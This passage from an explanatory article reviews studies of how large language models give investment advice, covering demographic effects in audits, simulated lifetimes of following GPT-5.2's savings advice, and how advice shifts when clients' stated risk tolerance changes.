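The prompts conveyed gender and ethnicity mainly through names, such as Michael Anderson and Keisha Washington. With Claude, the odds of getting a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for women as for otherwise identical men, and 0.64 times as high for gig and contract workers as for salaried employees. The 45-year-old in the table has a 17% chance of getting the 90% portfolio, which would be 23% for a woman and 12% for a gig worker. Neither detail had a clear effect with GPT 5.5 or Gemini.

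Ethnicity had a clear effect only with Gemini. The odds for Black, Hispanic and Asian clients were 0.63 to 0.69 times those for white clients, which would lower the same man's chance from 37% to between 27% and 29%.

These findings are less certain than they look. The May 2026 preprint of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, which used only the first of the five runs, reported no significant effect of gender or ethnicity. The published version adds four more runs with the same 1,000 clients. Its tests for each model treat all 5,000 answers as separate evidence, although repeats add much less information than new clients would. Agliata and Hasso did allow for the repeats when they compared the three models, and found no significant difference in the models' responses to gender and ethnicity.

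The experiment may have missed effects where it found no clear one. For gender, it could reliably detect an effect in GPT 5.5 only if the effect was at least as large as a change from a 50% to a 60% chance. Fieberg and colleagues also found no evidence of gender discrimination in their audit of 32 models.

### Wealth and investing experience

The Bond University experiment can't show how wealth or experience affects the advice, because every client had the same amount to invest and the prompts didn't mention experience.

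Fieberg and colleagues varied clients' investing experience. They found that larger models respond more to clients' characteristics than smaller models do, but this finding covers all the characteristics together. It could hold even if experience had little influence, because the models respond so strongly to risk preferences.

Ross and Lo varied both wealth and experience. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, all details except the risk answer had a combined importance of 12%, so neither wealth nor experience can have had more than that. For the full GPT-5.4, the limit is 45%, so either could have had a substantial effect. The models' rounding could also hide small effects. Without search, at least 89% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five, so a detail that should change the equity share by a point or two would often leave it unchanged.

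Wealth had a clearer influence on cash. For the full GPT-5.4, the client's liquid assets were the most important detail in deciding how much to keep in cash and savings accounts, with a share of 30%, or 48% with web search. This is sensible, because someone with little money at hand needs to keep more of it safe and available. It also means that a model can respond to wealth without changing its estimate of how much risk the client wants.

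Another audit combined wealth and experience in a single detail. *How large language models incorporate venture capital into investor portfolios* reports that four models recommended more venture capital to accredited investors than to ordinary ones. In the United States, people can become accredited by being rich, earning a lot or holding certain professional licences, so the label suggests both money and knowledge. It also affects what a person may legally buy, which alone justifies different advice.

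### Why the same details count for more when named alone

In Cho and colleagues' persona experiment, wealth and experience each moved the risk score by at least 16 points out of 40. In the audits, the other details explain much less once the client has stated an answer about risk. The most plausible reason is that a model told only that a client is rich has to infer the client's willingness to take risk, and its training text links that willingness with wealth. That inference is unnecessary when the client states how much risk they will take.

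The effect of naming wealth alone then has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of one step of risk tolerance × difference in inferred tolerance)

Suppose a model raises the equity share by 20 points for each step up in risk tolerance and by only 2 points if the client is rich, but assumes rich clients are 0.7 of a step more risk tolerant when they don't mention risk. If the prompt mentions wealth but not risk tolerance, being rich raises the equity share by 2 + 20 × 0.7 = 16 points. If a rich client and a less wealthy one both say their risk tolerance is moderate, the rich client's equity share is only 2 points higher.

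Other explanations are possible. One is the difference in task, since Cho and colleagues' models played investors and the audited models advised clients. Each detail might also count for less in a longer prompt because there are more of them. And importance shares must add up to 100%, so adding one powerful detail lowers all the other shares even if the effects of those details in percentage points stay the same.

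A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would ask one model to recommend an equity share for a rich client and a poor one, first with no other details, then with the same attitude to risk stated for both, and then with an irrelevant detail of the same length instead, such as a home town. If missing information is the reason, the gap between the two clients should shrink when they state their attitude to risk and stay the same when they name their town. If the length of the prompt is the reason, either addition should shrink the gap. Measuring the gap in percentage points would avoid the problem with shares. Agliata and Hasso suggest a similar test for gender and ethnicity, leaving out one financial detail at a time. They suspect that their complete profiles kept those effects small.

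In the closest existing test to removing the client's answer to the risk question, Bakshi and colleagues cast doubt on that answer. They gave seven models the profiles of real American households, with a note that people often change their answer. Most of the models then gave the answer less weight and relied more on the client's age. For Mistral Large 4, the standard deviation in advice due to age doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points, while the standard deviation due to financial assets hardly changed, from 3.0 to 3.3 points.

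The explanation predicts the result for age but not the one for wealth. Wealth moved the persona scores more than age did, so a model that gives less weight to a doubtful risk answer should have shifted at least as much weight to wealth as to age. The wealth effect in the persona experiment may therefore come largely from the task of playing an investor. This evidence is limited, though, because a doubtful answer still gives the model some information, and leaving the answer out could have a different effect.

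Real users often leave out details about their finances. According to Stanford GSB, people with low financial literacy write prompts that convey less of this information. If models fill the gaps with what is typical for the client's age or background, these users get more stereotyped advice than the clients in the audits did.

### Clients who could hardly exist

Varying every detail independently produces some implausible clients. Ross and Lo's method can generate a 75-year-old who plans to invest for more than 30 years, or someone with $8 million in savings and an income of $15,000. In the Bond University experiment, about one client in nine is 62 and has a 30-year investment horizon, and some of these clients are saving for a house deposit.

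Models have probably seen little advice written for clients with unusual combinations of details, so their answers to these clients may be a poor guide to how they treat ordinary ones. Yet these clients count as much as any others in the averages. The estimated effect of age, for example, comes partly from comparing 62-year-olds with 28-year-olds when both have 30 years to invest. Leaving out the strangest combinations would help, but age and horizon would then be correlated again, and researchers would need more clients to tell their effects apart. Profiles of real households, such as the ones Bakshi and colleagues used, have the same drawback.

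Average effects can also hide how client details interact. In life-cycle theory, wealth lowers the equity share of a worker with secure pay and raises that of a retiree who pays the rent out of savings. Even if a language model's advice followed the theory perfectly, these effects could cancel out, and an audit that reported only the average effect of wealth would show none. A random forest can capture such interactions, but a single importance share doesn't show whether a detail raised or lowered the recommended equity share, or for which clients.

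Many of the people most likely to ask a free chatbot for help have little money and no investing experience. Of these audits, only Ross and Lo's varied wealth and experience separately, and it reports how important each was instead of how much each changed the equity share. It is therefore unknown how much less stock a model would recommend to a beginner with $20,000 than to an expert with $600,000 if both were the same age and described their risk tolerance as moderate.

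## Prompts written by real people and followed over a simulated lifetime

The invented clients in the audits always stated how much risk they would take, and this usually affected their portfolios more than any other detail. Real people often don't mention risk. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked US adults to request investment advice in their own words, only 40% used any word about risk, such as "safer" or "aggressive". When describing their finances, 65% gave a number of some kind and 34% gave a dollar amount. The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies to such prompts every year from age 22 to 89.

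### From a prompt to the next year's savings

Choukhmane and colleagues recruited the writers through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Each person described their situation and wrote two requests for advice, one on spending and one on dividing savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 of the 1,000 sets of prompts because they failed a check for AI-written answers, and another 15 because they were off topic or too vague. They sorted the remaining 952 into 12 groups by employment, age and income.

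The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people who start at 22 with no savings and retire at 65. A life-cycle model based on US data supplies their pay, job losses, taxes and investment returns. The paper illustrates one year with a 26-year-old employee.

1. The employee earns $68,810 before tax and $62,223 after it, and has $17,938 in bonds and cash and $6,442 in stock funds.
2. The simulation draws a prompt at random from the matching group. Its writer is 25, earns about $75,000 and has about $80,000 saved. They want to go out more without sacrificing their savings, and they ask where to put money now that interest rates are falling. The simulation replaces the age, pay and savings with the employee's own and leaves everything else as it was, including the rent of $1,700 a month.
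3. GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words. It recommends an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15% to 25% of gross pay, and broad index funds for long-term money. It also suggests moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into amounts for the year: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 to add to bonds and cash, and $12,445 to add to stock funds.
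5. The simulation draws a pay rise and a year of returns. At 27, the employee earns $73,016 and has $23,805 in bonds and cash and $19,505 in stock funds.

The employee's equity share rises from 26% to 45% in a year because most of the new savings go into stocks, although the reply never mentions a target percentage. GPT-5.2 usually advises people on where to put new savings and seldom tells them to move money they have already invested. If a good year for stocks lifts someone's equity share from 60% to 65%, it tends to stay near 65%. The equity shares in this study therefore build up over many years of advice. They are hard to compare with the audits' results because they aren't the percentages GPT-5.2 would name if a client of a certain age asked for a portfolio.

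In this example, GPT-5 Mini made a small error when converting the prose into amounts. It applied GPT-5.2's recommended percentage of gross pay to pay after tax, which lowered the stock contribution from $13,762 to $12,445. The $5,400 for bonds and cash is twelve times $450, the midpoint of the monthly fun money, so GPT-5 Mini may also have counted spending money as savings. But topping up the emergency fund to 4.5 months' pay would take $5,396, so the amount could also be right. To test the conversion step, the researchers added all the person's financial details to the prompt and had GPT-5.2 give the amounts directly. The equity shares by age were very similar.

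### Equity shares by age

The table compares the average equity share of employed people who follow GPT-5.2's advice with the average share in the life-cycle model and the share given by the "100 minus age" rule at the midpoint of each age range.

| Age | Following GPT-5.2's advice | Life-cycle model | "100 minus age" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% | 75% |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% | 66% |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% | 56% |
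| 50–59 | 66% | 67% | 46% |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% | 38% |

People who follow the advice hold about 65% in stocks on average. Their equity share rises until about age 45 and then declines, as nearly all the norms recommend for older clients. It falls by 14 percentage points between the forties and the early sixties, less than the 25 points in the life-cycle model or the 18 under "100 minus age". A typical target-date fund would cut the share by about 35 points over the same years, judging by the formula the researchers used whenever GPT-5.2 recommended such a fund. Passive drift probably explains part of the difference. Stocks usually earn more than bonds, so their share of a portfolio tends to rise if nobody rebalances it.

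The advice and the life-cycle model give almost the same equity shares after age 50, but this is little evidence that those shares are right. The model's shares depend on risk aversion, which the researchers estimated by fitting the model to the advice.

The table describes people who have followed the advice since they were 22. Someone who asks for the first time at 50 would see a much smaller change. The survey respondents had an average equity share of about 30%, with no decline before 55, and a third of them owned no stocks. When the researchers took the advice given in reply to each respondent's prompt and applied it to that person's current savings, the average equity share rose by only about 5 points. Following the advice every year raised it by as much as 40 points.

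The age pattern also doesn't show how GPT-5.2 responds to age alone. As the simulated people grow older, the simulation draws their prompts from older writers, who have different worries. The simulated people also get much richer, with average savings among the employed rising from $47,000 in their twenties to $2.1 million in their early sixties. Choukhmane and colleagues don't report a separate effect of wealth on the equity share.

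The advice changes with the topics people raise. The simulation picks prompts at random within each group, so similar people get different prompts by chance. Prompts that mentioned the state of the economy, usually inflation or a recession, lowered the equity share by about 2 points that year, and so did prompts that mentioned risk. This effect isn't comparable to the much larger effect of the stated risk answer in the audits, because it averages over cautious and bold remarks and measures one year's change in a portfolio that mostly stays the same.

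### Why life-cycle theory can't reproduce the advice to the young

To summarise the advice, the researchers looked for the preferences that would lead someone to choose it on their own. They solved the life-cycle model for 24,321 combinations of risk aversion and the discount factor, which measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.96 values spending next year at 96% of the same spending now. The researchers kept the combination that produced savings and equity shares closest to those of people who follow GPT-5.2's advice.

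The best fit was a risk aversion of 5.3 and a discount factor of 1.034. The risk aversion is ordinary, but a discount factor above 1 is unusual because it describes someone who would always rather spend money next year than now. This value reflects how much saving GPT-5.2 recommends. People who follow its advice typically have over $1 million by 65, and in 98% of cases the advice from then on is to withdraw no more than 4% a year.

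Even with this combination, the fitted model puts far more in stocks than GPT-5.2 does between the ages of 25 and 45. With the study's assumptions of a 6.4% excess return and 20% volatility, a risk aversion of 5.3 gives a base share of 30%, almost the same as in the earlier examples. The average employed person in their twenties has savings of $47,000. If their future earnings are worth $1 million today, they should put all their savings into stocks, like the young worker in those examples. Lowering that to the 45% in the table would take a risk aversion of about 80. But anyone that averse to risk would hold less than 5% in stocks near retirement, when the advice leaves people with 59%. The fitted model uses one level of risk aversion for life, so it can't match the advice at both ages.

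GPT-5.2's advice follows a simpler rule, which is to fill the emergency fund before buying stocks. A fund worth 4.5 months of average after-tax pay is about 35% of average savings for people in their twenties but only 11% for people in their thirties. The equity share therefore rises as savings grow, even if the person's attitude to risk hasn't changed.

GPT-5.2 isn't necessarily wrong where its advice differs from the theory. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues explain that the theory would come closer to the advice if people's pay tended to rise and fall with the stock market and if starting to invest had a cost. Their life-cycle model also leaves out sudden expenses such as hospital bills and car repairs, which are among the main reasons to keep an emergency fund.

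However, a reserve is useful only if people spend it when they need it. Simulated people who follow GPT-5.2's advice give up some stock returns when young to build a reserve, then spend little of it when they lose their jobs. Their income falls by about half, and the spending that GPT-5.2 recommends falls by about as much, even though they have plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely drops.

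Better prompts solve part of this problem. The researchers wrote a long prompt that listed all of a person's finances, stated what returns to expect and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The portfolios stayed broadly similar, so vague prompts are probably not the main reason young people's equity shares are low.

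### Financial literacy and experience with AI

To compare groups of users, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, keeping everyone's pay, job losses and market returns the same in every run. Any difference in the results therefore comes from what the groups wrote and how GPT-5.2 replied.

Of the 952 people, 598 got at least one question wrong on a standard five-question test of financial literacy and were counted as less literate. That group includes 345 people who got four questions right. The replies to the group's prompts led to an equity share 1.64 percentage points lower, on average, between the ages of 22 and 60, and to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at 60. GPT-5.2 didn't tell this group to save less, so the wealth gap comes mainly from their investments. The percentage gap is estimated more precisely than the dollar gap, which has a standard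 error of about $26,000 in the March version and could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimate.

Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, attributes the gap to less literate people writing less informative prompts, but the paper's counts support this only weakly. Among people with three or fewer correct answers, 41% mentioned a dollar amount, compared with 48% of those with a perfect score. The questions they asked probably matter too. One of the less literate writers said they knew very little about stocks and asked which ones to buy. A writer with a perfect score traded futures several times a day with a $10,000 account and wanted to improve the strategy. The trader's prompt contains far more investment language, but few planners would consider the trader a better investor than the beginner.

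Experience with AI made a larger difference. Prompts from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months led to $100,000, or 5.7%, less wealth at 60. Nearly all of this came from lower saving, since the two groups' equity shares differed by only 0.43 points. In the paper's examples, an AI user tells the model to assume it is a financial analyst with more than 20 years' experience, while a non-user asks for a budget on $20 an hour that leaves $200 a month for savings. The simulation replaces the prompt writer's pay and current savings but apparently keeps their plans, so a modest savings goal can carry over to a simulated person who could afford to save more.

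Neither measure captures investing experience. Someone who has owned funds for thirty years may never have asked a chatbot about them, and people can learn the answers to a literacy test without ever owning a stock. The study therefore doesn't show how much less stock a model would recommend to a beginner. If experience matters about as much as financial literacy, the difference may be small, since 1.64 points is about a tenth of the gap between neighbouring Schwab portfolios. But literacy is a poor substitute for experience, because more than half of the "less literate" group missed only one question.

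### What people write and how the model treats a label

Two groups can get different advice because they write different prompts or because the model responds differently to who they are. Choukhmane and colleagues call the first cause demand and the second supply. To separate the two for gender, they used the 83% of prompts that gave no sign of whether a man or a woman had written them. Each time the simulation used one of these prompts, it added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. This is a label test, an experiment that changes one stated characteristic in an otherwise identical prompt. Here, the prompts' real authors are also known.

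The table gives the effect, in percentage points, on the share of savings in diversified stock funds after one year. The baseline is a prompt written by a man and labelled as a man's.

| Author of the prompt | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

What women wrote accounts for 0.96 of the 1.50 points, or about two-thirds. GPT-5.2's response to the label accounts for the other third, assuming the two effects add up. Both effects are several times larger than their standard errors. The same experiment with race found smaller differences in portfolios and no clear effect of the labels.

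The experiment doesn't support applying the two-thirds and one-third split to the $60,000 gender gap in wealth at age 60, as Vereckey does in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. The experiment measured changes over a single year, and it added an explicit statement of gender that the prompts' writers had not made. In ordinary use, a model would have to guess a person's gender from hints in the prompt or earlier conversations, and it might respond differently to those.

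No published study appears to have reported the same split for age, wealth or investing experience. Audits can't measure it because researchers write every profile. The profiles that Fieberg and colleagues used, for example, can show how models treat a stated level of experience but not how real beginners phrase their questions. Beginners might be advised to hold fewer stocks mainly because they ask for something safe, which they could change by learning to ask better questions, or mainly because they call themselves beginners, which is largely up to developers to address.

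The experiment would be harder to run for age, wealth and investing experience than for gender. A prompt that mentions grandchildren or a first job reveals the writer's rough age, so adding "I am 30" or "I am 60" would often contradict it. Adding a sum of money would contradict many descriptions of debts and unpaid bills. Investing experience looks easier, since a sentence such as "I have never invested before" would fit any prompt that doesn't mention past investments.

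### Other models, repeated answers and real behaviour

The main results held when the researchers repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, instead of GPT-5.2. The fitted risk aversion was 5.1 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the discount factors were 1.054 and 1.032. Both models produced similar equity shares by age and the same sharp cuts in spending after a job loss. But the paper reports the gaps by literacy, AI experience and gender only for GPT-5.2, so they may differ in newer models.

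For an individual user, chance affects the equity share more than any of these gaps do. The researchers ran each respondent's prompt through the full process five times and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting equity shares. The median standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points, about four times the literacy gap. It fell to 1.6 points when they reused the same reply and repeated only its conversion into amounts, so most of the variation comes from GPT-5.2 writing a different reply each time. Someone who asks once could not tell whether a low equity share came from their wording or from chance.

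The simulated people also follow every recommendation exactly, which real people don't, although there is some evidence that real users act on such advice. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant on a US wealth management platform to their trades. Adopting the assistant raised their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, had some of about 4,000 Americans talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and the conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Neither result suggests that people would follow the advice exactly for forty years.

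Real conversations also allow follow-up questions. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 had to answer at once, in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years. A chatbot that first asked about risk tolerance, debts and retirement date could reduce the gaps between people who write detailed prompts and people who don't. It could also make the client's stated risk tolerance dominate the advice as much as it did in the audits.

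The sample is another reason for caution. Nobody in it was over 80, and people over 70 and those on the lowest incomes were under-represented. All the advice in retirement comes from 132 people's prompts, so the equity shares after 65 are less reliable than the earlier ones. Nearly half the respondents had recently used AI for financial advice or information, a far larger share than Gallup found among US adults. The two surveys asked different questions, but people who take surveys online are probably more used to chatbots than the public is. If so, the average prompt from the public would be more like the non-users' prompts, which led to slower growth in simulated savings.

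## What happens when the same person answers twice

In the audits, the client's stated answer about risk influenced the advice most, but each invented client had only one fixed answer. Real people often answer differently when asked again. To measure how this affects the advice they would get, Bakshi and colleagues took 800 American households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and gave both answers to seven current models.

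### How often people change their answer

The answers come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve asks households about their money. One question is how much financial risk people are willing to take when they save or invest: none, average, above average or substantial. In 3,712 households the same person answered in both years, and 41% of these people chose a different answer the second time. Most moved by one level, and 7.5% moved by two or more. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

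Some of these people may have changed their minds because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. Bricker, Bucks and colleagues (2011), in *Surveying the Aftermath of the Storm*, found that the share of families unwilling to take any risk rose by 11.8 percentage points among those that fell furthest in the wealth ranking, and by about 5 points among those that roughly kept their place. But Bakshi and colleagues report that the average answer changed by only about a tenth of a level, so many people must have become more willing to take risks. A general turn towards caution can therefore explain only a small part of the 41%.

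People also change their answers when there is no crisis. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and questioned some of them again six months later. One question asked them to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Bakshi and colleagues compared the ratings of the 171 people who answered it both times. For 36% of them, the rating changed by two points or more, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57.

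*How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?* (Sahm, 2007) studied about 12,000 Americans aged 45 to 70. Interviewers asked them to choose between a job with a secure income and one that might double their lifetime income or cut it by a third. Nearly half of those who faced such choices more than once switched their answers. Changes in people's own income or wealth had no measurable effect on how much risk they accepted. They accepted more risk when consumers across the country felt more confident, but this effect faded within a year.

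According to *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018), emotions and stress can also temporarily change people's willingness to take risks. A client who answers cautiously after a bad week may be describing their mood accurately, but an adviser planning a thirty-year portfolio should treat that mood as noise.

### How far the advice moves

Each prompt in the audit gave a household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the risk question. The researchers changed only the answer and kept every other fact at its 2007 value. The models replied with a single number, the percentage of financial assets to hold in stocks.

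The table shows the average change in that number, in percentage points. The last column gives the change per level the answer moved.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice | Per level of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
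| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

One profile describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets who is willing to take average risks. If moving up one level of risk tolerance raises the equity share by 27 percentage points, a client like this would hold about $10,000 more in stocks after choosing "above average" instead.

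Random variation in the models' replies explains little of this. Sending the same prompt twice changed the advice by 4.2 points at most, and setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference. Replies varied much less here than when GPT-5.2 answered real people's prompts in prose, probably because a single number leaves less room to vary. Rewording the prompt moved no model's average change by more than 2.5 points. The researchers tried telling the models that they had a legal duty to act in the client's best interest, letting the client speak in the first person, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash.

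The prompts didn't include when the client would need the money. In the Bond University experiment, that timing mattered nearly as much as the answer about risk, so a client who mentions it might see a smaller change.

Real households' portfolios also vary with their risk answers, but less than the models' advice does. Otherwise similar households whose risk answers are one level apart differ by 10.4 percentage points in their equity share, and the models' advice varies 1.9 to 2.7 times as much. Bakshi and colleagues base no conclusions on this comparison because many households leave their portfolios unchanged for years.

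The researchers described 100 households from the 2022 survey to the models eleven times, once for each rating from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended equity share by 5 to 8 points, depending on the model. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any client, whatever their age or wealth.

### Why the advice is least stable for younger clients

Averaged over the seven models, the advice changed between the two answers by 20.4 points for clients under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. It changed by 17.1 points for the poorest third of clients by net worth and 11.2 for the richest third.

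These differences arise because some groups change their answers more often and because the advice moves further when some groups do. Half of the clients under 40 in the audit changed their answer, and the advice for them then moved by 38 points on average. Among clients aged 60 and over, 31% changed their answer and the advice moved by 29 points. If the younger clients had changed their answers as rarely as the older ones, the average movement across all younger clients would have been about 13 points instead of 20. If they had changed their answers as often as they did, but the advice had moved only as far as it did for older clients, the average would have been about 16. The age gap therefore comes more from how often clients change their answers than from how far the advice moves when they do.

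The recommended stock share changes more with the risk rating for younger clients because age affects the models' advice more at high ratings than at low ones. At a rating of 0, the models recommend few or no stocks at any age. At a rating of 10, they recommend about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and about 55% for clients aged 60 and over. The recommended share therefore moves by 8.4 percentage points per rating point for the younger clients, compared with 5.2 for the older ones.

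A lower ceiling for older clients agrees with nearly all the planning norms, but the unstable advice for young clients does not. Under life-cycle theory, the young worker in the earlier examples should keep all her savings in stocks even if her risk aversion doubles, because half of her $324,000 target is still far more than the $50,000 she has saved. The same change should cut the older worker's share in stocks from 46% to 23%. In theory, then, a different answer often matters least to young people with small savings, but the models' advice changes most for young people.

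The gap between the poorest and richest thirds of the 800 households has a different explanation. In the test with eleven ratings, changing a client's answer affected the models' advice about equally for poor and rich clients. The gap arises partly because the poorest third are younger, with a median age of 40 compared with 55 for the richest third. They also changed their answers somewhat more often, and 62% of their changes were to or from refusing all risk, compared with 39% among the richest third. Those changes have a large effect because the models recommend almost no stocks to people who refuse all risk.

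Bakshi and colleagues separated these influences with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others fixed. When they considered net worth alone, the advice changed by 2.2 points less for people with ten times the net worth. Among people of the same age, income and education, that difference shrank to 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of age remained, with the advice changing by 2.5 points less for every additional ten years of age.

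The results don't cover the poorest people, because the researchers left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets. This appears to have removed 853 of the 3,712. Advice to these people may be even less stable, since Sahm found more random variation in the answers of people with less education, income and wealth.

### How strongly advice should respond to one answer

An adviser who knows that an answer is partly noise should respond to it less strongly. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of unreliable test scores, gives a formula for how much less. The adviser first predicts the client's answer from facts such as age and income, then moves only part of the way from that prediction towards the answer the client gave:

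estimated attitude = predicted answer + weight × (stated answer − predicted answer)

weight = (reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in attitude. R² is the share that the facts can predict. Bakshi and colleagues put reliability at 0.47, the correlation between the two interviews, and R² at 0.21:

weight = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

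The facts leave 79% of the variation in answers unexplained. Real attitudes account for 26 of those 79 percentage points and noise for the other 53. When a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, only about a third of the difference is likely to reflect the client's real attitudes.

Suppose the answers are numbered from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk, and the facts about a client predict a 2. If the client answers 3, the adviser should work with an estimate of 2.33. If the client answers 2 the next time, the estimate falls to 2. The portfolio should then change a third as much as it would if the adviser took both answers at face value.

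To test whether the models already allowed for unreliable answers, the researchers added a note saying that answers to this question are very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly without the note as with it, which suggests that they treat the answer as exact by default. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly. The models' advice moved between 2.4 times (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 3.3 times (Mistral Large 4) as much as the formula recommends.

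These ratios measure consistency, not whether the portfolios are right. Any adviser, human or model, who takes answers at face value will score about 3 (1 divided by 0.33). Even an adviser who recommended more stocks to people who wanted less risk would get that score. An adviser who told everyone to hold 10% in stocks would be perfectly consistent but would serve many clients badly.

The calculation also assumes that the errors in people's answers are unrelated to their real attitudes and to the facts in the profile, and that each extra level of risk tolerance has the same effect on the advice. Bakshi and colleagues tried a version that doesn't treat the four answers as equally spaced, which lowered the ratios to between 2.0 and 2.7.

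The assumption that the correlation of 0.47 measures reliability is more doubtful, because it treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as an error, including changes of mind caused by the crisis. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, used data on 579,114 people to separate random error from real change over time. They estimate a reliability of 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks in finance and other areas of life. At a reliability of 0.6, the models' advice moves 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as the formula recommends, so "about twice" has better support than "about three times".

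The remaining assumption, which nobody can check, is that a model's response to the note about reliability shows how it would treat a client whose attitude it knew exactly. The ratios are too high if a model ignores the note and keeps discounting the answer, and too low if it takes the note as a request to rely on the answer even more. If reliability were as high as 0.8, which is above any figure Bakshi and colleagues know of for a single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the recommended response and the other six models would still exceed it by 30% to 50%.

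### Warning the model or asking the client

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. The researchers told the models that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This reduced the average change in advice by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

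The warning also changed the advice. Most models relied more on the client's age, and their recommendations for all clients moved towards a similar middle portfolio. The average share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those who had chosen the two boldest answers. Because cautious answers are common, six models recommended more stocks overall.

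The side effect was larger for some of the people from Basel and Berlin. Claude Haiku 5.5 recommended 16 points more in stocks on average after a similar warning. These people's profiles contained little besides the rating, so a model that gave less weight to the answer had almost nothing else to base its advice on.

The researchers added the same people's answers to three more questions, which asked how likely they would be to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. Six models' advice became somewhat steadier for the same person, but also more alike for different people. Only Mistral Large 4 showed a small but detectable improvement in steadiness relative to the differences between people. All seven models also recommended fewer stocks, by 6 to 12 points on average.

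A better questionnaire might still help, because the three questions were about particular products rather than a single attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions are considerably more reliable than single questions. A standard formula predicts that averaging three equally good questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would raise reliability to 0.73. The adviser could then give a changed answer a weight of about 0.6 instead of 0.33. Nobody has yet tested such a questionnaire with these models.

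The most successful remedy was to ask the client about the change. The researchers wrote scripts for 200 of the households, each with an earlier answer on file and a new answer one level away. The adviser asked which answer was now correct and whether the change was deliberate. In one script, the client said they had misunderstood the question and that the earlier answer still held. In another, the client confirmed that they had changed their mind. Good advice should stay the same in the first case and change in the second.

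| What the model received | Change in advice when the new answer was a mistake | Change in advice when the client had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| New answer only | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| New answer and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Clarifying question and reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning weakened the response to mistakes and to real changes equally, because the model couldn't tell them apart. With the clarifying question, a mistaken answer changed the advice about as much as sending an identical prompt twice did. This held for every model and age group. For clients under 40, the unwanted change fell from 41.9 points to 2.5. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement comes from the information in the reply.

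These are ideal conditions, since the reply stated exactly which answer to use. The result shows that models follow a clear correction, but not that real clients can recognise which of their answers was the mistake. Some may not know why they answered differently, and others may repeat the earlier answer just to appear consistent. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ask it unprompted. A first-time client has no earlier answer to compare, although an adviser could still ask about an answer that doesn't seem to fit the client's circumstances.

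### When steadier advice overrides the client

Suppose the client with $37,000 now says that no financial risk is acceptable. Moving from 4% to 22% in stocks means holding about $8,100 in stocks instead of $1,500. If stocks fall by a third, the client loses $2,700 instead of $500. If the client meant the answer, an adviser who chose 22% has exposed them to a loss they explicitly declined. If the answer was a slip or reflected a passing mood, holding only 4% costs the client about $330 a year in expected returns, assuming stocks earn 5 percentage points more a year than safe assets.

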